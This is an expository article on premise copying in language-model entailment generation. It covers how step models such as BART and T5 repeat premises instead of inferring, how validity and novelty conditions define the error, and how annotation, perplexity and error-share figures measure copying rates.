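# Premise copying in language-model entailment: what it is, how it is measured, and how training data changes it

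## Generating a conclusion from premises

Premise copying is a failure in which a language model, asked to draw a new conclusion from given statements, repeats one of them word for word or nearly so. Yang, Deng and Chen give a typical example in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022). The first statement is that planting trees increases the amount of trees in an environment, and the second is that tree roots reduce soil erosion. EntailmentWriter, introduced by Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), produced "Plants trees increases the amount of trees in an environment", which repeats the first statement with a grammatical error. Yang and colleagues' newer system produced "Planting trees decreases soil erosion".

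If the two statements are true, the copied sentence is also true, apart from the slip. But the model has not used the fact about roots, so it has made no inference. Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had already reported the same behaviour in other models in *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions*. They used a language model called BART, while Yang and colleagues used another, T5, to generate their proof steps. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and each group could retrain its model on one or two graphics cards.

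### Entailment, recognised and generated

A premise is a statement taken as given in an argument, and a conclusion is a statement drawn from the premises. Premises entail a conclusion when it follows from them, but fields differ in how strictly they define "follows". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the logician's definition, under which an argument is deductively valid if the conclusion must be true when all the premises are true. For example, the premises "if a university charges high fees, only the rich enrol there" and "this university charges high fees" entail "only the rich enrol at this university". On the standard account, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, the consequences of a set of claims include the claims themselves, so a copied premise automatically passes this strict test.

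Language researchers usually use a looser standard. Dalvi and colleagues accept a step if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer", a phrase they take from earlier work on textual entailment. This standard allows unstated background knowledge. The tree-planting inference needs such knowledge, since neither premise includes the fact that a planted tree will grow roots or that the soil it stands on might wash away.

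For a long time, the usual task was recognising entailment, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair, typically as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". In *Generating Natural Language Inference Chains*, Kolesnyk, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016) proposed entailment generation as a separate task, arguing that most applications have only the premise and must generate the hypothesis. They trained a neural network to do this on the 183,416 training pairs labelled "entailment" in a larger collection. When they checked 100 outputs by hand, 82% followed from the input. The most common method was trimming, as when the network turned "He is driving a beautiful red car" into "A man is driving a car".

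Generation is harder to score because many different sentences can be right. Kolesnyk and colleagues compared their network with a simpler one using BLEU, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference answer, and found almost no difference (43.1 against 42.8). The difference was clear in the hand check, where their network scored 82% and the simpler one 71.7%.

If a recognition model receives the same sentence as premise and hypothesis, "entailment" is the correct label, so high recognition scores are weak evidence that a model can produce anything new. A model that generates a conclusion from one premise can still do little more than shorten it. Generating from two premises is more demanding, because the conclusion should normally need both.

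### The step model

Bostrom and colleagues built models for one inference at a time. A step model takes one or more premises and writes the conclusion of a single step. In symbols it is a probability distribution

p(y | x1, …, xn)

where x1 to xn are the premises and y is a candidate conclusion. The model assigns every possible sentence y some probability, given those premises, and a good step model puts most of the probability on sentences that follow from the premises and go beyond them.

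They trained a separate model for each logical operation. One operation, contraposition, swaps and negates the two parts of a single premise: "Pesticides that contain DDT harm birds" becomes "Pesticides that do not harm birds do not contain DDT". The other, substitution, replaces a class with one of its members. In one of their test cases, the running example here, the premises are "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely", and the conclusion is "RSA lets people exchange messages securely".

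In these terms, premise copying means that the model assigns much of the probability to sentences identical or nearly identical to one of the x's. In the RSA example, the likely copy is the second premise. It has the same last four words as the correct conclusion, and its verb differs by one letter, so the two sentences differ almost entirely in their subjects.

A model of this kind does not score a sentence in one go. It works through tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

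p(y | x1, …, xn) = p(y1 | x1, …, xn) × p(y2 | y1, x1, …, xn) × … × p(yT | y1, …, yT−1, x1, …, xn)

Here y1 to yT are the tokens of the conclusion. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the premises and the earlier conclusion tokens.

BART and T5 are sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder turns the input text into lists of numbers and a decoder uses these to produce the output text token by token. Pretraining on large amounts of general text gave them a broad command of English but no particular skill at deduction. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of a specific task. For a step model, each example consists of some premises and a reference conclusion, the sentence that the makers of the data regard as the right answer.

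Bostrom and colleagues fine-tuned BART-Large. They joined the premises in random order, fed them to the encoder, and trained the decoder to produce the reference conclusion. One pass through the data took at most an hour on two graphics cards. In preliminary experiments, a second pass always made the results worse because the model began to overfit.

The standard training objective for such models is next-token prediction. At each position, the decoder receives the premises and the reference conclusion up to that point, and training adjusts the model to make the next reference token more probable. It does this by minimizing the loss, which is the average of −log p over the reference tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The loss gives "RSA" in the running example no more weight than "people" or "messages", although choosing "RSA" requires the inference and the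 other two words can be copied from the second premise.

### Perplexity

The same token probabilities yield a common measure of how well a model predicts a given sentence. Perplexity is the inverse of the sentence's probability, taken to the root of its length:

perplexity = p(y | x1, …, xn)^(−1/T)

If each word in the conclusion "RSA protects messages" counts as one token, and a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, the product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of the inverse, 64, which is 4. This means that the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when a model gives every token in the sentence a probability of 1.

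Another model might strongly favour copying the second premise, and so give a high probability to "Cryptographic" as the first word. If it gives "RSA" a probability of only 1/1,024 and the other two words the same probabilities as the first model does, the product falls to 1/32,768 and the perplexity rises to 32. That is eight times the first model's perplexity, because of one badly predicted word. The same mistake would raise perplexity less in a longer sentence with more easy words to average over.

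Reference perplexity is the model's perplexity on the reference conclusion. Lower is better because it means the model assigns that conclusion a higher probability. The metric is easy to compute because nobody has to read any output, but for the same reason it doesn't show what conclusion the model would generate itself.

### What the training data allow

Training can lower the loss through any rule that fits the examples, including rules that nobody intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In their toy demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does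 well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance when position no longer predicts the shape, because it had learned only where the shapes were. The intended rule was based on shape, but a rule based on position fit the training images equally well. Geirhos and colleagues add that a larger dataset does not by itself solve the problem, since large collections usually contain such regularities too.

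Repeating a premise could be a shortcut in this sense. If the reference conclusions in a training set reuse most of a premise, a model that relies on repetition will predict most of their tokens correctly. The source of the training examples therefore matters, and four sources recur in the experiments.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman presented MNLI, a recognition dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The premises come from existing texts in ten genres, including telephone transcripts and travel guides, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. To turn MNLI into generation data, Bostrom and colleagues kept the roughly 103,000 pairs labeled "entailment", each of which has a single premise.

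A program generated most of ProofWriter's data; people wrote or reworded only some smaller parts. The data grew out of RuleTaker, which Clark, Tafjord and Richardson described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Their software generates a small set of random facts and rules in formal logic, computes everything that follows, and puts the result into English with a handful of templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots), which produce sentences such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind". RuleTaker's questions are true-or-false. In *ProofWriter* (2020), Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark added proofs and trained models to generate the implications themselves. Bostrom and colleagues drew about 135,000 proof steps from ProofWriter.

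Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) built *QASC* by giving crowd workers a fact from school science and asking them to find a second fact in a large corpus, combine the two into a new one, and write a multiple-choice question about it. One worker combined "Differential heating of air produces wind" with the fact that wind is used for producing electricity, and concluded that differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production. An automatic check required the new fact to drop at least one term linking the two premises, here "wind", so a verbatim copy of either premise would have failed. The dataset has 9,980 questions, and its training set supplied about 8,000 combined facts for the experiments with BART.

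EntailmentBank, the dataset behind the tree-planting example, is smaller and more carefully made. Dalvi and colleagues trained three student annotators to explain the answers to 1,840 school science questions as trees of small inferences, with 5,881 steps in total. The work took about 600 paid hours. Bostrom and colleagues used roughly 3,000 of the steps for training.

### Why single steps matter

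Step models are built to be chained, because few questions of interest take only one step. ProofWriter, the system its dataset is named after, does this in the simplest way. Its input might contain the fact that Charlie is blue and the rules that blue people are kind and that kind people are young. The model generates one implication, "Charlie is kind", and the system adds it to the input. On the next call, the model can use that sentence to generate "Charlie is young". If the input also states that Charlie is big and that big young people are quiet, a third call yields "Charlie is quiet". The system repeats this process until the model returns "None", meaning that nothing new follows.

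If the first call had returned "Charlie is blue", the input for the second call would contain no new information. The sentence about kindness would still be missing, along with every conclusion that depends on it. A model that always outputs its most probable sentence could keep producing the same copy.

EntailmentWriter takes the hypothesis to be proved and writes a whole proof tree as one string of text, with the given facts as leaves, intermediate conclusions above them and the hypothesis at the root. In the tree-planting case, the hypothesis was that planting trees prevents soil from washing away. This follows from the better system's conclusion, that planting trees decreases soil erosion, given what erosion means. The copied sentence leaves more to prove. An intermediate conclusion replaces the premises beneath it, so a higher step that takes only the copied sentence as input has the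 information that there are more trees but nothing about roots or soil. NLProofS, the system of Yang and colleagues, reduces this risk with a verifier, a second model that scores each proposed step.

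## When a repeated premise counts as an error

Every statement entails itself, so a copied premise is always a valid conclusion, and calling it an error requires further argument. Yang and colleagues describe premise copying in two ways that do not quite agree. They list the copied tree-planting sentence among "invalid proof steps" in their table of examples, but they call such a step "technically valid but not useful" in an appendix on how they use copied premises to train their verifier. The appendix description is logically correct, but using it to count errors requires a definition of "useful".

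### The missing requirement

A good conclusion from several premises should meet two conditions. The premises together must entail it, and no single premise may entail it alone. With ⊨ for "entails" and ⊭ for "does not entail":

validity: x1, …, xn ⊨ y

novelty: xi ⊭ y, for every i from 1 to n

The conclusion "RSA lets people exchange messages securely" meets both the validity and novelty conditions, since one of its premises does not mention messages and the other does not mention RSA. A copy of either premise meets only the validity condition.

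Aristotle already defined a deduction as speech in which, certain things having been supposed, "something different from those supposed" follows of necessity, in the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*. But *Causal reasoning with mental models* points out that infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of premises, and that most of them are trivial, such as a premise joined to itself by "and". The novelty condition rejects that conclusion, even though it differs from the premise, because the premise alone entails it.

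The argument for the novelty condition is that a conclusion replaces the premises beneath it in a proof tree. If one premise entails y, that premise also entails everything y entails, so y carries nothing over from the other premises. No valid conclusion contains more than its premises do together, but a conclusion that needs both premises puts into one sentence what previously took two, and a later step can use it as a single input. This matters in a system such as SCSearch, presented in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022), where every step takes exactly two inputs.

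The novelty condition can reject good inferences under the looser standard of entailment, which allows unstated background knowledge. In 2021, Bostrom and colleagues gave their model the premises that the United States is in the northern hemisphere and that New York is in the United States. They reported as a success that it concluded New York is in the northern hemisphere. Most readers would draw that conclusion from the first premise alone, because they know where New York is, so the condition would reject the inference. It would reject many others too, since school science data consist largely of things that people already know. The solution is to specify a body of background knowledge, K, that leaves out the premises. The premises and K must then entail y, and no single premise may entail y when combined with K. Two annotators can still disagree about what belongs in K.

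### Hard cases

The requirement is easy to apply to a verbatim copy, which a program can detect by comparing strings, but a reworded copy is harder to detect. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a network called GenNLI that can write a hypothesis for a given premise and label. For the premise "A man is playing a flute" and the label "entailment", it wrote "A flute is being played by a man". This is correct for their task, which has only one premise, but it would be redundant as the conclusion of a two-premise step because the flute premise alone entails it. Finding such cases requires judging meaning, and a reasonable test for a restatement is whether each sentence entails the other. Whether the flute sentence is also "near-verbatim" depends on how much reordering one allows.

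Dropping a clause can leave a sentence that the premise entails but that does not entail the premise. McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, give the example of "Roses are red, and violets are blue", which entails "Violets are blue". This conclusion also fails the novelty condition. That seems right for a step with two premises, since the conclusion does not use the other premise. It is too strict when the task is to simplify one long sentence, as in the trimming that Kolesnyk and colleagues accepted as correct. Some trimmed sentences do not follow from the premise. "Alice believes Mary is lying" does not entail "Alice believes Mary", so this cut would fail the validity condition.

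Some correct conclusions closely resemble copies. One premise in the 2021 experiments was "Fossils are lost / destroyed when sedimentary rock changes to metamorphic rock". The other was that if fossils are destroyed in rock transition, there will be gaps in the fossil record. The model repeated the first premise in full and added "leaving gaps in the fossil record". Of the seventeen words in its conclusion, only "leaving" does not come from the premises. The conclusion is still a real inference, and Bostrom and colleagues counted it as valid. A rule that rejected any output containing a complete premise would have rejected this one.

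The definition would have failed if the model had joined the two fossil premises with "and". The model would have inferred nothing, yet the joined sentence would have met both conditions, because the premises entail it together and neither entails it alone. The annotation category used in 2021 avoids this problem by covering near-verbatim copies of "one or more" premises. A more general fix is to require that at least one clause of the conclusion need more than one premise. The clause about gaps in the record meets this requirement, but neither half of the joined sentence does.

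This repair has to work on clauses as they appear in the sentence, not on clauses in a logically equivalent form. The premises "Charlie is blue" and "If Charlie is blue, then Charlie is kind" together entail "Charlie is kind". In classical logic, that conclusion is equivalent to "Charlie is blue or kind, and Charlie is kind or not blue". The first premise alone entails the first clause, and the second premise alone entails the second. Any conclusion drawn from two premises can be split this way, so a definition that allowed equivalent forms would reject every such conclusion.

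Sometimes one premise already entails the other, as "John likes Baltimore a lot" entails "John likes Baltimore". Anything that follows from both then follows from the stronger premise alone, so no valid conclusion can meet the novelty condition, and the model fails whatever it writes. It is fairer to drop the weaker premise before scoring and treat the item as having one premise. With three premises, the definition can be too lenient. If the conclusion follows from two of them but from no single one, the step passes even though the third is idle. Excluding idle premises, which are a flaw in a proof but not copying, requires that no smaller set of premises entails y.

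Contraposition needs a different requirement. Its single premise entails every valid conclusion, so the novelty condition rejects them all. Checking for two-way entailment does not help either, because it cannot distinguish a copy from a correct answer. Given the premise "Pesticides that contain DDT harm birds", a model might answer with the correct contrapositive or with a reworded copy, "DDT-containing pesticides harm birds". Both mean the same as the premise, at least if one reads it as a rule without exceptions, but they differ in form. The requirement for a single-premise operation should therefore be that the premise entails y and that y has the form the operation produces.

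The last hard case is a pair of unrelated premises, such as "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "Tree roots reduce soil erosion". Nothing of interest follows from them beyond their conjunction. A step model has no way to indicate this unless its training data include a marker like ProofWriter's "None". The SCSearch paper notes that step models given incompatible premises tend to "back off" to copying. That may be their best available response, since it produces a true statement rather than a made-up link between cryptography and soil. Such pairs also occur in test data. According to Bostrom and colleagues, many fact pairs in QASC lack some context because the crowd workers combined them with a particular question in mind. A copy should therefore count as an error only when the premises support a new conclusion, and the model should have a way to indicate when they don't.

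An output counts as premise copying if it repeats a premise word for word, or nearly so, on an item that allowed a better answer. For a step with several premises, a better answer is a conclusion with at least one clause that no single premise supports. For contraposition and similar operations, it is a sentence in the required new form. Loosely reworded and trimmed premises are redundant by the same standard, but they are worth counting separately because a model that rewords a premise has done more than repeat it.

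### Copying words and copying statements

Good conclusions reuse words from the premise, so reuse alone cannot be the error. GenNLI, a classifier, gives some evidence of how much reuse helps. For each possible label, it calculates the probability of the hypothesis given the premise and that label, then picks the label that makes the hypothesis most probable. It therefore has to be good at predicting hypotheses word by word. For each word, its copy mechanism computes the probability of taking that word from the premise.

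Ding and colleagues added the copying mechanism because they noticed that people often write a hypothesis by slightly changing the premise, such as by inserting "not" or replacing "soccer game" with "sport". When they removed it, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 74.4% on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and from 62.6% to 54.7% on RTE, a smaller one with only two labels, where guessing would score about 50%. These figures measure how well the system recognises entailment and are weak evidence of the quality of what it writes. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, they found no consistent benefit from copying.

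The sentences GenNLI wrote stayed close to their premises, which Ding and colleagues attributed to heavy reliance on the copy mechanism. Given the premise "There is no child holding a water gun or getting sprayed with water" and the label "contradiction", the network wrote "A child is holding a water gun". Every word of that sentence occurs in the premise, but it contradicts the premise. The flute sentence also keeps nearly all the words of its premise, but it keeps the meaning as well. A measure of word overlap would give the two outputs similar scores.

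Penalizing every reused word would therefore also penalize words that the correct conclusion needs. In the RSA example, the correct conclusion has to contain "people exchange messages securely" in some form, but the penalty for that phrase would be as large as the penalty for failing to put "RSA" at the front.

### Mistaking overlap for entailment

A verbatim copy always meets the validity condition, but some related errors do not. The closest is a mistake in recognising entailment. McCoy and Linzen define the subsequence heuristic as the assumption that a sentence entails every unbroken run of words within it. This assumption often gives the right answer, as in the roses and violets example. To test whether models relied on it, they generated pairs in which it fails, such as the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They kept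 88 pairs that annotators judged sensible and in which they judged the hypothesis not entailed. Five neural networks trained on MNLI scored between 3% and 24% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the correct answers came from pairs whose premise contained a negation word. After McCoy and Linzen removed those words, no network scored above 3%.

A broader version, the lexical overlap heuristic, assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. Under that rule, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" would entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer". *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether much larger models follow either rule. Asked directly, without worked examples, GPT-4 rejected every lexical overlap pair that did not follow, but only 73.5% of such subsequence pairs. Gemini-Pro rejected 97.7% and 48.6%, respectively.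 In one case, Gemini-Pro answered that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entailed that the professor had recommended them, and its explanation described the two statements as "syntactically identical".

More recent evidence is patchy. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and training them out, and tests it on BERT-base, a small model from 2018. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on pairs where the sentences share words but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. The new method raised the second score to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points across three training runs. For larger models, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that strong results on metaphor inference correlate with high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, but sentence length varied along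 with overlap. The heuristic clearly survives in small classifiers with ordinary training, but its strength in the leading models of late 2026 is still unknown.

Developers may use a recognition model to check the output of a step model. If the recognition model follows the subsequence heuristic, it would approve a copied premise as well as "Alice believes Mary".

### Judging by prior knowledge

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) use "attestation bias" for a model's tendency to affirm an entailment when the hypothesis was probably stated in its training text, regardless of the premise. This is close to the opposite of copying, because the model largely ignores the premise instead of relying on it too heavily.

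To measure how a model's belief in a hypothesis affects its entailment judgments, McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. After the swap, nearly every correct answer is "no entailment", though a manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were true entailments by accident. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when they judged the hypothesis true.

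In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-premise test on newer open models. Their score is the rate of "entailment" answers for hypotheses the model believes minus the rate for the rest, in percentage points. They compared worked examples alone, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs. In one such pair, the premise that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London entails that he died there. Memory doesn't help with these pairs, so the model has to use the premise.

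| Model | Examples only | With step-by-step reasoning | After counterfactual fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The bias shrank in every model but never disappeared. The contest SemEval-2026 Task 11 addressed a closely related bias called the content effect, in which an argument's plausibility sways judgements of its validity. For example, a biased model might reject the valid argument "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly." According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the contest score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect, so even a small bias lowers the score substantially.

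Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report a system with 100% accuracy and no measured bias on three of the four subtasks. On the other, which mixed twelve languages and added distracting premises, it reached 89.06% accuracy with a content effect of 2.89, which cut its score to 37.78. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that 4-billion-parameter reasoning models showed a larger content effect when asked directly whether an argument was valid than when they translated it into formal logic for a separate prover to check. Specialised training or a prover can therefore remove most of the bias on short formal arguments, but these results don't show how a large general-purpose model behaves without such help.

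### Inventing content from the goal

Step models make another error when their input includes the statement they are supposed to prove. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the goal was "The next new moon will occur on June 30". The premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after its last occurrence. EntailmentWriter's output was that the next new moon would occur "28 days after June 2". Neither premise mentions June, but 28 days after June 2 is June 30, so the invented date makes the goal true. NLProofS used only the premises, and its output was that the new moon would occur 28 days after the last one.

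The invented sentence contains information that the premises lack, so no single premise entails it and it would pass the novelty condition. It fails the validity condition for the same reason. A system that writes whole proofs can also go wrong by declaring the goal proved before it has gathered enough evidence.

SCSearch prevents this kind of invention by withholding the goal from the step model and using it only to choose which pairs of statements to try first. In its designers' evaluation, annotators checked 100 steps from each system and accepted 82.3% of SCSearch's, against 65.0% for a model that was given the goal and wrote the whole proof at once. A version of SCSearch without one of its training stages scored 74.0%, so withholding the goal cannot explain the whole gap. A step model without the goal may also produce many valid conclusions that do not help the proof, so Yang and colleagues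 gave their model the goal and relied on the verifier to catch inventions.

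## How the copying rate is measured

A copying rate is the number of copied premises divided by the number of outputs. In published work, researchers define a copy in different ways, and some divide by all the steps a model wrote while others divide only by the faulty ones.

### Sorting outputs by hand

In Bostrom and colleagues' 2021 experiments with BART, the first author read the models' conclusions and put each into one of six categories, which the paper defines as follows.

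| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Valid | Consistent with the premises and not a trivial repeat of them |
| Valid with minor grammar errors | Valid, with slips such as a wrong verb ending |
| Repeats premises | A near-verbatim copy of one or more premises |
| Unsupported | True, but does not follow from the premises |
| Incompatible | Contradicts the premises, or is false in itself |
| Incomprehensible | Too ungrammatical to interpret |

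The annotator saw the outputs in shuffled order, without the names of the models that wrote them. This was a sensible precaution, because the annotator had helped build one of the competing models and borderline cases are common.

The paper's last author then relabelled some of the outputs for QASC, the dataset of combined science facts. The two annotators found similar proportions of valid conclusions but differed slightly on the boundaries between the non-valid categories. "Repeats premises" is one of those categories, so this check supports the validity figures better than any count of copies. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were relabelled or give a coefficient of agreement. Its tables list the share of valid conclusions for each model, but the share of repeats appears only in bar charts.

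*METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares EntailmentWriter with its own system, which builds a proof tree from separate modules for different kinds of inference. The comparison sorts steps into four categories. The "valid" category also excludes trivial repeats, which have their own category. "Unsupported" steps have conclusions that conflict with the premises, are unrelated to them or do not follow from them. Steps with "missing premises" would be correct with one more of the available facts.

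The two schemes could treat a loosely reworded premise differently. Hong and colleagues' category covers any conclusion that "trivially repeats" a premise, which fits a paraphrase reasonably well. The 2021 category requires a near-verbatim copy, and "valid" also excludes trivial repeats, so an annotator who followed the wording strictly would have no obvious category for the paraphrase.

Three students judged the METGEN steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

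kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on 40% of steps by chance, a kappa of 0.85 means they agreed on 91%. That is high, but it covers all four categories together. The nine disputed steps in every hundred could be spread evenly across the categories, or they could all concern copying. If the annotators found only about ten copies in a hundred steps, nine disputes over copying would make the count of copies almost useless without lowering the overall kappa.

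Hong and colleagues sampled 100 steps from the trees that each system produced when the input included irrelevant facts. For EntailmentWriter, 38% of the sampled steps were valid and 17% had missing premises. For METGEN, the figures were 70% and 2%. The share of repeats is again shown only in a chart, but the remaining steps were either repeats or unsupported conclusions, so repeats made up at most 45% of EntailmentWriter's steps and at most 28% of METGEN's.

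### Shares of errors and shares of steps

Two other papers report a number for repetition. Dalvi and colleagues sampled 100 of EntailmentWriter's steps from trees that did not fully match the reference, and found 30 correct and 13 nearly correct. Of the invalid steps, 41% repeated an input sentence, 47% drew conclusions that did not follow, and 12% drew correct conclusions that either differed from the reference or did not help to prove the hypothesis.

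The 41% is a share of the invalid steps, but the paper does not give their number. If the 13 nearly correct steps count as invalid, 70 of the 100 sampled steps were invalid, and about 29 of those were repetition. Otherwise, 57 were invalid, and about 23 were repetition. The published percentages do not show which count is right, because neither fits them exactly. No whole number out of 70 rounds to 12%, and none out of 57 rounds to 41%, so at least one percentage must have been adjusted to make the total 100. The third class makes the count less clear still, because it includes correct conclusions among the invalid steps.

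EntailmentWriter's copying rate over all steps was probably lower than 23 to 29 in 100, because the sample left out every tree that matched the reference perfectly, and such trees probably contain few copies. They made up 35% of the test trees in the easiest version of the task and 26% when the input contained distractors.

Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, present IRGR, a system that looks up new premises before each step. They examined 50 trees that contained errors, with distractors in the input. Repetition made up 17% of the step errors, conclusions that did not follow made up 56%, and correct but mismatched or irrelevant steps made up 27%. The paper does not report how many steps the 50 trees contained or how many of those steps were faulty, so readers cannot convert the 17% into a rate per step.

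The two papers' figures don't establish that IRGR copied less than half as often as EntailmentWriter, because they give repetition as a share of each model's errors, not of all its steps. Suppose two models each write 100 steps and copy a premise in 10 of them. If the first makes 15 other errors, repetition is 10 of its 25 errors, or 40%. If the second makes 50 other errors, repetition is 10 of its 60 errors, or 17%. Those shares are almost the same as the published ones, even though the two models copy equally often. If a model stopped making every other kind of error, repetition would rise to 100% of its errors without any increase in copying.

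Part of the gap also comes from the class of correct but mismatched steps, which is larger in the IRGR analysis. Without that class, repetition rises to 47% of EntailmentWriter's errors and 23% of IRGR's. The ratio is still about two to one, but it still compares shares of errors. To give a usable copying rate, a paper has to sample from all of a model's steps, including those in perfect trees, and report the number of steps.

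### What counts as valid

Researchers sometimes report only the share of valid conclusions. If "valid" excludes copies, as it does in the schemes with six and four categories, the copying rate can be no higher than the remaining share. Other papers do not exclude copies from "valid", so this limit does not apply to them.

To evaluate SCSearch, their system for searching over pairs of statements, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) instead asked three annotators whether each step's conclusion could be inferred from the input premises "with minimal additional world knowledge". The annotators again did not know which system wrote each step. A conclusion that copies a premise passes this test. The results section describes the accepted steps as valid inferences and does not mention excluding copies. The error analysis covers steps that force unrelated premises together and mistakes carried over from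 earlier steps, but not copying.

The search procedure only partly filters out copies. It discards any conclusion it has already generated, but it does not check conclusions against the original premises, so a copy of a premise can get through once.

SCSearch's 82.3% is therefore not comparable with a 2021 validity figure, although none of this shows that the annotators accepted many copies. If they accepted ten copies among its 100 sampled steps, the 2021 criterion would lower the rate to about 72%. The correction for the rival that writes whole proofs, which scored 65.0%, could be larger or smaller, so the gap between the systems could widen or narrow.

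A third usage comes from *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021), whose annotators translated explanations into formal logic and then classified them. One of the five categories, "Valid, but redundant premises", explicitly includes arguments whose conclusion repeats one of several premises. This scheme counts a copy as valid but separates it from arguments that need all their premises. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022) instead excludes copying in its definition of the model, which should favour correct and useful conclusions and should not simply copy a premise. This is a goal for the model, and an evaluation can still use a looser test.

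Results from Dalvi and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They trained a version of EntailmentWriter that received only a question and its answer and had to write every sentence of the explanation itself. On questions from outside its training data, about 35% of the trees in a sample were "valid, non-vacuous". About a quarter of the rest, or 16% of the total, were valid but largely repeated the question and answer. The sample would therefore score about 35% if repetition were excluded and 51% if it were allowed. These trees repeated the question and answer rather than a premise, but premise copying would affect the score in the same way. Reporting one figure for conclusions that follow and another for those that follow and add something would avoid the ambiguity.

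### Why perplexity misleads

Hand annotation is slow, so researchers also use automatic scores. Reference perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the correct conclusion, is the easiest to compute, but it is a very poor measure of copying.

On QASC, the BART model trained on MNLI had a reference perplexity of 3.83, better than the 4.82 of ParaPattern, the 2021 paper's own model. But only 8% of the MNLI model's conclusions were valid and new, compared with 73% of ParaPattern's. Bostrom and colleagues attribute this to the MNLI model's tendency to repeat premises. QASC's reference conclusions share many words with their premises, so a model that assigns high probability to a copy also predicts most of the reference correctly.

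Perplexity hides a preference for copying because the model is always given the correct earlier words. Suppose the conclusion is "RSA lets people exchange messages securely", with each of its six words counted as one token. A model inclined to copy the second premise, "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely", might give "RSA" a probability of 1/20 but, once given that word, assign each of the other five a probability of 0.98. Its perplexity is 1.68. A better model might give every word a probability of 1/2 because it divides the other half among equally good wordings, such as "allows" for "lets". Its perplexity is 2, which is worse. But when the models generate their own text, the first starts with "RSA" once in twenty attempts, and the second does so half the time. If the first model starts by copying the premise, its opening word is not replaced with "RSA", so it goes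 on to copy the rest.

High perplexity is not a reliable sign of copying either. A version of ParaPattern trained without reworded premises also tended to repeat its input on QASC, but its perplexity was 39.7. Bostrom and colleagues interpret this copying as a fallback when the model has low confidence, and the MNLI model's copying as a confident preference. Of the two models that tended to copy, one had a lower perplexity than ParaPattern itself and the other a much higher one. Among the other models, GPT-2, an older language model used without fine-tuning, had a perplexity of 7.03 and produced no valid conclusions, while BART fine-tuned on EntailmentBank had a similar perplexity, 6.61, and 72% of its conclusions were valid.

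The same probabilities can be used more directly, to measure how likely the model is to write the premise itself. One option in SCSearch computes the probability that the step model will repeat the first of its two inputs, and treats a high value as a sign that the two don't belong together. The 2022 paper tests this number only as a guide to which pairs to combine. It worked poorly, reaching 19.7% of the goals in the easier task, while trying the earliest pairs first reached 33.5%. That result is little evidence of how well the number measures copying. A fair test would compare the probability of each premise with the probability of the reference conclusion, and check whether the comparison predicts what the model writes.

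### Similarity to the reference

BLEURT is a learned score of how closely a sentence matches a reference in meaning. Its advantage is that it scores the text a model writes, but a copied premise can also score well if it closely resembles the correct conclusion.

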